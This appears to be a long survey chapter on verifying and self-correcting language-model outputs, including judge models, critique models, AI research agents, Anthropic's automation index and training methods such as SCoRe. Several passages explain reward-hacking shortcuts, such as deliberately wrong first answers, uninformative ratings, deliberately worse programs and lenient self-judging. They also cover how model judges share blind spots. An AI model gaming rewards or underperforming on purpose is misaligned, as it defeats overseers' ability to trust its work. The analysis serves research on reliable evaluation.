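Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Researchers therefore count how often the models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. If the models chose independently and at random among the nine wrong options on a ten-option question, they would match one time in nine.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used this measure and found more agreement between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the measure adjusted for accuracy. This is a problem when checking a strong model, because the most capable judge available is usually another strong model. Some of the agreement may be harmless, since certain wrong answers are closer to the right one and better models may choose them more often.

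*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors and concludes that no rule for combining answers without labels can recover the correct ones the vote missed. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a vote that gives weak models the same weight as strong ones can lose to the best model for that reason alone, and a rule that weighted the models differently might do better. Identifying the best model also requires marking the answers first.

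When models agree on an answer marked wrong, it can also mean that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same option, and on six other questions 36 of them did. The paper traces such agreement to flaws in the test. Questions that every model gets "wrong" are therefore a good place for a person to start checking a benchmark.

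### Whether a weaker verifier can help

In the AIME selection study, answers chosen by a judge weaker than the model that wrote them scored 39.6%, compared with about 35% for a single sample. Jain's conclusion that an external verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the model that wrote the answers is therefore true when the alternative is letting that model choose for itself, but not when the alternative is a single sample.

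A weaker model may be more useful as a second judge than as a replacement for the first. If the first judge misses 20% of wrong answers, a strong second judge that also misses 20%, but shares three quarters of the first one's misses, leaves 15% undetected. A weaker judge that misses 40%, independently of the first, leaves only 8%. These figures are invented, and the weaker judge might reject many more right answers, but the example shows why a developer shouldn't choose a second judge by accuracy alone.

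Direct evidence on the question is thin, and the reward-model studies disagreed about whether a small verifier can help a large generator.

### Rubrics and prompted judges

A rubric is a written list of scoring criteria. A developer might ask a model whether a legal answer names the right statute, states the deadline and applies both to the client's facts, instead of asking it to rate the answer from 1 to 10. The checklists in RefineBench work this way. Separate criteria leave a judge less room to reward confident prose, and when two judges disagree, a person can see which criteria they scored differently. But a rubric, like a formal specification, covers only what someone wrote into it, so a derivative paper can get full marks if no criterion mentions originality.

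A developer can check whether a judge applies the rubric as an expert would by having both mark the same answers and comparing the results.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 76 | 4 |
| Expert fails | 14 | 6 |

The two agree on 82% of the answers, barely more than the 80% for a judge that passed everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them passes an answer, then

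κ = (p − e) / (1 − e) = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge's false acceptance rate is 70% and its false rejection rate is 5%.

The expert's labels can also correct the judge's later scores. If the judge passes 85% of a new batch, the estimated share that the expert would pass is

(0.85 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 60%

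The estimate assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new batch, and it is sensitive to those rates. If the false acceptance rate were 60%, the estimate would be 71%. The expert failed only 20 answers, which is too few to determine which rate is right.

Human experts disagree with one another too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A judge model that matched one committee perfectly would still often disagree with the other.

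Some benchmarks use human work as a reference point but leave the judging to models. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a rotating panel of leading models to judge agents in its GDPval-AA v2 test. It sets human performance at 1,000 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818, which on the usual formula means the judges would prefer its work to the human work in about 99% of comparisons. Rotating the judges limits the effect of any one model's preference for its own work, but it does much less about a bias that all the judges share. The human reference point can't correct a shared bias, because the same judges decide how the human work compares.

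### Critiques that help people find flaws

A model can also help a person judge by pointing out possible flaws for them to confirm. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including ones that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers also found signs that models had relevant knowledge that didn't appear in their critiques.

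In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, partly on programs in which contractors had inserted bugs, so they knew which bugs a good critique should find. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than the paid human reviewers.

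CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Suppose a program has five bugs. A cautious critic makes four comments, three of which identify real bugs, while a thorough one makes 12 and finds all five. With the thorough critic, the reviewer has to dismiss seven false alarms instead of one and may change code that was correct. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance with a search method that made critiques longer or shorter. People working with the critic mostly filtered its comments. Together they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

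Both studies concern short texts and old models. A more recent experiment by Kirgis and colleagues shows what model critiques find in a long piece of work and what is left for experts to find.

### Research papers graded by the original authors

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. The answers weren't on the web, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

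The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and by the engineering, which the agent had done almost entirely without help, and they found a few minor results interesting.

The agent received plenty of criticism from models before it submitted anything. A copy of the agent, given only the finished paper and a review form, acted as a referee, and three outside AI review tools also commented. The copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the experts' objections. For example, it called the personas paper's traits "hand-picked" and pointed out that six failed statistics don't prove that nothing works. But it listed these serious faults among many small ones. The agent needed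 to redesign the experiments, but it added caveats and narrowed its claims instead. It also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The experts therefore contributed mainly by judging which faults were fatal. They also supplied a verdict that the model reviews could not. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't measure how often the AI referee would reject a good paper. A reviewer that rejects every paper would also have rejected these two, so measuring that rate would require testing the referee on good papers.

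Two of the outside AI tools were free and the third cost $60 per review. The human reviews took days of work by people with rare expertise, so the study covers only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A further run on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, but newer models may do better.

### Anthropic's index of AI research automation

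In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which is from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached AL4, or "leads", for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

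Anthropic's own models made these ratings, using internal work records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The line between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement, and over 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, so a slightly more generous reading of "leads" could move a large share of tasks across the line. The records may also leave out spoken decisions, which would make people's contribution look smaller than it was. A constant bias would affect the trend less than the level, but only if the rater and the records stayed comparable over the six months.

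*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside group METR, estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. The main result, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and did little fully autonomous work, which fits the absence of AL5 in the index.

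These findings support the direction of the index but don't confirm the 26%, because the pace of improvement is different from the share of work Claude leads. They also show why people's reports about AI need checking. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Productivity at individual tasks can rise much more than the pace of the whole project, so the two figures are compatible, but the first is not an estimate of the second. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

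METR also disagreed with Anthropic on some points. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

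METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff for more than eleven weeks, along with some 15 interviews and a lot of Anthropic's staff time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Its judgement was independent, but most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which could also redact the published report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could say when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence,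 but outsiders can't examine that evidence.

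## Training models to check and correct themselves

Tests, answer keys and expert reviewers take time or money each time someone uses them, and many tasks have none. Developers can get some of their benefit by using them during training. For example, a program can check a model's corrections to thousands of practice answers against a key, and training can make the successful corrections more likely. The model may then correct itself better on new problems without a key. This still counts as intrinsic self-correction because the model receives no external signal while it revises.

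What the model learns depends on which behaviour earned the reward, and there is often an easier way to earn it than careful checking.

### Why copying corrections fails

The obvious method is to collect good corrections and fine-tune a model on them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model answered a problem, received a note that its solution might contain an error, and answered again.

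The researchers built their training examples in two ways. For STaR, they kept the runs in which the second answer corrected a wrong first answer. For Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong answer with a separately sampled right one. They also made a version of each with added pairs in which both answers were right, to show the model that it should sometimes leave an answer alone. The table compares the results with those of SCoRe, the method they later developed. All figures are percentages of the 500 test problems.

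| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right–right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right–right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

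Training the model to copy corrections mostly taught it to stop changing its answers. With the second version of Pair-SFT, no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

The examples also became outdated as training went on, because they contained the original model's mistakes and the updated model made different ones. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own current answers.

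Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes, but it doesn't prevent collapse. A model earns the full reward if it gets the answer right the first time and then repeats it, so the reward can rise without the model learning to correct anything. When the researchers rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved together and the difference between them didn't grow.

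### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe makes it harder for a model to get the reward without correcting its answers. Its first stage rewards correct second answers, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Since the first answers can barely improve, the model has to write better second answers to get the reward.

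The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The table shows the total reward for both answers if α is 2, a value chosen for illustration.

| First answer | Second answer | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
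| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus triples the penalty for ruining a right answer, from 1 to 3. It also means that correcting a mistake earns more reward than being right twice. If training credits the first answer with the total reward, a model could increase its reward by getting that answer wrong on purpose. There was no sign of this on MATH, where first answers were 60.0% accurate with or without the bonus.

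Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points, but raised it by 4.4 points after SCoRe training. Kumar and colleagues report the difference, 15.6 points, as the improvement in self-correction. Most of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The break rate fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the fix rate rose from 9.7% to 14.5%. The original model's break rate may have been so high partly because the prompt suggested there was an error, which also lowered accuracy in the 2023 experiments by Huang and colleagues.

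A stronger baseline, the same model trained by reinforcement learning to give a single answer, scored 61.8%. SCoRe's second answers beat that by 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 problems, but took two calls per problem instead of one. Revision also helped when computation was equal. With 32 samples per problem, voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 answers and revising each one before the vote raised it by 10.5.

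The gain was larger in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, using MBPP's unit tests for the reward, and then tested it on HumanEval without showing it any tests. Revision raised the trained model's score from 52.4% to 64.6%. Before training, revision had raised it from 53.7% to 56.7%. They trained only one round of correction, so these results don't show whether further rounds would help.

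### Re-checking inside the chain of thought

Reasoning models learn to check their work without a separate revision step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward depended only on its final answers and formatting, but checking still became more common because some of the outputs with correct answers contained it.

If 4 of the 16 sampled outputs for a question are right, the mean reward (ignoring the formatting reward) is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output gets a training weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The weight applies to every token in the output. If a right output contains the word "wait" followed by a correction, training makes both more probable, but a "wait" followed by a pointless repetition of correct algebra gets the same credit if that output is also right.

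*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's responses grew steadily longer during training and that its use of "wait" suddenly increased at one point. In one example, an intermediate version of the model tried to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice to get a fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis, notes that "alternatively" often marks the same behaviour.

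Passages in a model's reasoning that look like self-correction rarely change an answer once the model has written one. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the successive candidate answers in the reasoning of eight models. More than 90% of the later reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

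Re-checking may still be useful. The counts start once the model has a candidate answer, so they leave out mistakes it catches earlier in its calculation, which may be where checking helps most. The percentages are also shares of reflections, not of problems, so if a model reflects five times per problem, a 2% share could correct as many as one answer in ten. And confirming a right answer is better than changing it to a wrong one. But "let me double-check" followed by the same answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the models also confirmed their wrong answers.

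### Training one model to solve and to judge

Developers can also reward a model for judging its own answers correctly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One rewarded right answers, while the other rewarded only correct verdicts on the model's own answers, which a program had marked against a key. The second method used equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch, because a weak model could otherwise have earned most of the reward by always writing "incorrect".

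The researchers then had the models judge solutions written by a different model, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Verdict accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in self-verification. The results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. If that trend continued, the asymmetry could disappear in even larger models, but the researchers did not test any.

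Training models to judge solutions also seemed to help them solve problems. Averaged over six problem sets, the models trained only to judge solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, in order of size, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained to solve. Judging a solution involves doing much of the same mathematics, which makes the result less surprising. Training to solve was also a weak baseline. On three of four problem sets, it raised the smallest model's majority-vote score only one to two points above the untrained model's, and on AIME 2025 the score fell.

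A clearer benefit was shorter reasoning, with the largest model using about a quarter as many tokens after learning to judge as after learning to solve. Chen and colleagues think it stopped performing "fake" checks, which look like verification but have little effect on the answer. To test whether the remaining checks worked, they gave the models partial solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted mistakes. The model trained to judge recovered most often. When training alternated between judging and solving, the smallest, middle and largest models solved 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% of problems on average. Alternating gave the best results for the smallest and largest models, and was almost level with training only to judge for the middle one.

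Singh and colleagues, who developed V1's method of comparing answers in pairs, also trained a model to solve and judge at the same time. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote several programs for each problem and then rated pairs of them. Unit tests determined the reward for both tasks. If v is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, each rating earned

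1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, otherwise 0

averaged over the two programs in the pair. The cut-off at 0.2 prevents a shortcut. Without it, a model could rate every program 0.5 and always collect half of the reward. But the cut-off also rewards overconfidence. If a program has a 60% chance of being correct, the best strategy is to rate it 1, so the ratings shouldn't be read as probabilities.

In a second shortcut, the model could earn rewards as a judge by writing worse programs, since an empty program is easy to recognise as wrong. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the judge only on pairs that contained at least one correct program.

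With these safeguards, the model's success rate on a single try on three benchmarks was 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training used eight outputs per problem, so the gain didn't come from extra sampling. Results were worse on every benchmark when the judge practised on programs collected before training instead of the model's latest ones.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, give a similar reason for joint training. They found that a general reward model added little when it scored answers from a model with specialised training, because it hadn't been trained on similar answers. Training a model to solve and judge at the same time avoids this mismatch.

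### Rewarding an accurate assessment of a proof

A written proof may not have a final answer that is easy to mark, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had human experts score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers then trained a verifier to write a critique of each proof and predict its score. But a verifier could correctly predict a score of 0 while inventing the flaw. To discourage this, experts also scored the critiques, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the problems described in a critique were real.

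They then trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. Before this training, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward was

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the written assessment. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model scores it accurately and describes the flaws properly, and 0 if the model gives it full marks. Like OpenAI's confession training, this rewards honesty about failure. But the reward treats the verifier's score as correct, so if the verifier misses a mistake, the model earns more by missing it too.

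Experts supplied labels only in the early rounds of training. In the last two rounds, a program collected many critiques of each proof and had the meta-verifier check them. It labelled a proof as flawed if the meta-verifier confirmed problems in enough of the critiques, and as correct if it confirmed none. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures. A flawed proof would enter the training data labelled as correct if no critique identified its mistakes.

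The evidence on revision varies in quality. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model's proofs scored higher as it revised them up to seven times, guided only by its own assessments. But the scores came from the project's own verifier, which had also supplied the training reward.

The competition results are more convincing because human experts marked the proofs. For each problem, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. The proofs for all the fully solved problems passed the 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its proofs.

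If each check had an independent 5% chance of catching a given mistake, all 64 would miss it less than 4% of the time. Repeated verdicts from one model are far from independent, so the true miss rate could be much higher. The experts' marks suggest that shared blind spots had little effect on these 24 competition problems, although the sample is small.

### A verifier trained with the solution in view

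A model may be unable to find a mistake in its own solution but able to find it when it can compare that solution with a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used this to produce critiques for training without human critics. One copy of the small model Qwen3-8B, the teacher, saw the problem, an attempted solution and the reference solution. Another copy, the student, saw only the problem and the attempt. Training reduced

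D(V_student(· | x, y) ‖ V_teacher(· | x, y, y*))

where x is the problem, y the attempt, y* the reference solution and D a measure of the difference between the two copies' probabilities for the text of a verdict and critique. The student wrote the critiques during training, and the teacher's probabilities showed how to change them. A second reward encouraged correct verdicts. Afterwards, the student worked without the reference solution.

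Fine-tuning the student on critiques written by the teacher brought no improvement. Wu and Raghunathan's explanation is that once the student's text departs from the teacher's examples, the student is in a situation its training didn't cover. Kumar and colleagues explain the failure of copied corrections in much the same way.

The researchers tested the verifier in a loop of up to 20 rounds on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time. The final success rate was 27.4% with the trained verifier, compared with 20.6% when an untrained copy of the model was the verifier. On problems that the model had failed in all 32 trial attempts, the trained verifier raised the rate to 5.5%, about twice the rate with the untrained one. Smaller verifiers also helped. One with 4 billion parameters brought the success rate on the first group to 26.4%, so a trained verifier doesn't have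 to be as large as the model it checks.

The researchers supplied perfect verdicts from an answer key to measure the value of the critiques separately. Adding the untrained model's critiques raised accuracy by 5.2 points over just stating that the solution was wrong, and using the trained model's critiques instead raised it by another 3.2 points. The training therefore improved the critiques as well as the verdicts.

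Wu and Raghunathan then trained the problem-solving model inside the loop while keeping the verifier fixed. The model attempted a problem, was given the critique, revised its answer, and received a reward if its final answer matched the answer key. They started from a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Training of the problem-solving model | First answer, no verifier | After 20 rounds of revision |
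|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with its own critiques | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

First answers improved by 7.5 points, although the training rewarded only the answer at the end of the loop. Additional ordinary training brought no gain. First answers still improved by 6.1 points when the model used its own critiques and never saw a reference solution. The loop may help because a model that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no useful reward, and several rounds of revision give it more chances to succeed. Both cases still required the answer key, which determined which revisions the training reinforced.

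### Rewards from the model's own judgement

Some methods also remove the answer key. A self-rewarding model scores its own outputs and trains on those scores. With a majority-vote reward, the model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one receives a reward. A confidence reward gives more to answers that the model considers more probable. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) describes earlier work on confidence rewards that used neither labels nor outside rewards.

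These rewards can improve a model because its most common answer is right more often than a single sample. For example, on 80 of 100 questions, a model might give the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 20, it might give the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A single sample would be right 54% of the time on average. If a majority-vote reward trained the model until it always gave its most common answer, accuracy would rise to 80%.

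That is also the accuracy a vote would have reached before training, so the model has only learned to give its most common answer on the first try. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME 2024, the same effect could raise single-try accuracy from 77.9% to at most 86.7%, its accuracy with voting. To exceed that, the model would have to learn something from one question that changes its most common answer to another question.

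On the other 20 questions, training makes the error permanent. Before training, ten samples had a 97% chance of including the right answer, which a good verifier could have picked out. After training, that chance is zero. Agreement among the model's samples also stops being informative, because the model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong.

A further weakness of a confidence reward is that probable text can be wrong. When Codex chose among its own programs by average log-probability, it recovered only a small part of the possible gain. A model rewarded directly for probability can also raise its score by writing repetitive, predictable text. A self-rewarding model can raise its score by becoming a more lenient judge. Using a fixed copy of the original model as the judge would prevent this, but the trained model could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as happens with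 other over-optimised scores.

Singh and colleagues had to block shortcuts in V1 even though unit tests supplied the correct verdicts. Without such tests, the reward would give no sign that the programs were getting worse. As a related precaution, DeepSeek used rewards from a learned preference model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

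### Training on answers that pass the model's own checks

Self-Verified Distillation shows that a model's own verdicts can help improve its performance under limited conditions. Lee and Liang gave Qwen3 models questions in mathematics, science and programming without answers. Each model wrote eight solutions per question and put each one through three checks. It first inferred the question from the solution and compared the result with the real one, then checked the facts and logic, and finally checked whether the solution was correct. It ran each check five times, and the researchers fine-tuned it only on solutions that passed every time.

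The table shows the average gain in percentage points on two test sets per subject.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

The paper's abstract gives larger gains for Qwen3-4B, such as 16.7 points in mathematics, because it adds the gains on the two test sets. The model's score on AIME 2026 rose from 59.3% to 69.3%, or about three more correct answers out of 30.

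Strict checks are better suited to collecting training data than to revision. Requiring nine favourable verdicts out of nine rejects many right answers but accepts few wrong ones. If half of a model's answers were right, then at the error rates Samanta and colleagues measured, 85% of the accepted answers would be right, compared with 68% after a single verdict. The false rejections would send many right answers back for changes in a revision loop, but in data collection they only mean that the model has to write more solutions. However, a strict filter may keep mostly easy questions, from which the model has little to learn.

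The filter made a clear difference in programming, where training on unfiltered solutions left Qwen3-4B worse than before. Lee and Liang contrast this with Simple Self-Distillation, another 2026 method, which improved code generation by training on unfiltered outputs, but they don't explain why the results differ. In mathematics, asking only whether a solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points, and the additional kinds of check added another 3.5.

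The gains look much like those from bringing out answers a model already favours. When the researchers used the same checks to choose among eight fresh answers to each test question, instead of to train the model, Qwen3-4B scored 68.0% on AIME 2026, close to the 69.3% it reached after training. Training cut the calls needed per question from as many as 168 to one, but there is little evidence that it taught the model to solve problems that selection could not.

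The experiment is also a mild test of whether self-training collapses, for two reasons. The model went through the procedure only once, so its errors could not build up over repeated rounds. And Lee and Liang chose which saved version of each model to test by its score on separate questions with known answers. The training data contained no labels, but they still used labels to choose when to stop, which could have screened out versions that had started to get worse.

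### Transfer to tasks without a checker

| Method | What an outside source checked | When | Tested without the checker on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Answers and unit tests | Throughout training | New problems in mathematics and programming |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Answers and test cases | Throughout training | Mathematics, programming and graduate-level science |
| Training on verdicts alone | The answers being judged | Throughout training | Mathematics, including another model's solutions |
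| V1's joint training | Unit tests | Throughout training | New programming problems |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert scores for proofs and critiques | Early rounds | New competition proofs |
| Trained verifier in the loop | Reference solutions and final answers | Throughout training | New problems in mathematics and science |
| Self-Verified Distillation | Answers to validation questions | When choosing a version | Mathematics, science and programming |

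In nearly every case, the test problems resemble the training problems and have answers that a program can mark. This includes the science tests of Wu and Raghunathan's trained verifier, which raised the success rate on the hardest group of questions from 1.5% to 21.0%. The researchers had applied their whole training procedure to science, with reference answers. The result shows that the procedure works in science as well as mathematics, but a verifier trained only on mathematics might not have helped with the science questions.

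DeepSeek-R1 gives some indirect evidence about tasks that are harder to mark. It was trained extensively on checked answers, but revising without help didn't raise its low score on RefineBench, which includes essays and legal questions. It could fix most of its answers once told what was missing. Some of the training may still have transferred, since the model may have done its useful checking before the first answer, but it didn't notice most of the criteria its answers had missed.

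Shao and colleagues' approach could extend to such tasks because it starts from expert scores instead of an answer key. Experts would have to score a sample of legal memos or research papers, and critiques of them. Mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof is complete, but separate NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same research papers. A verifier trained on one committee's decisions would learn that committee's preferences as well as its ability to find mistakes.
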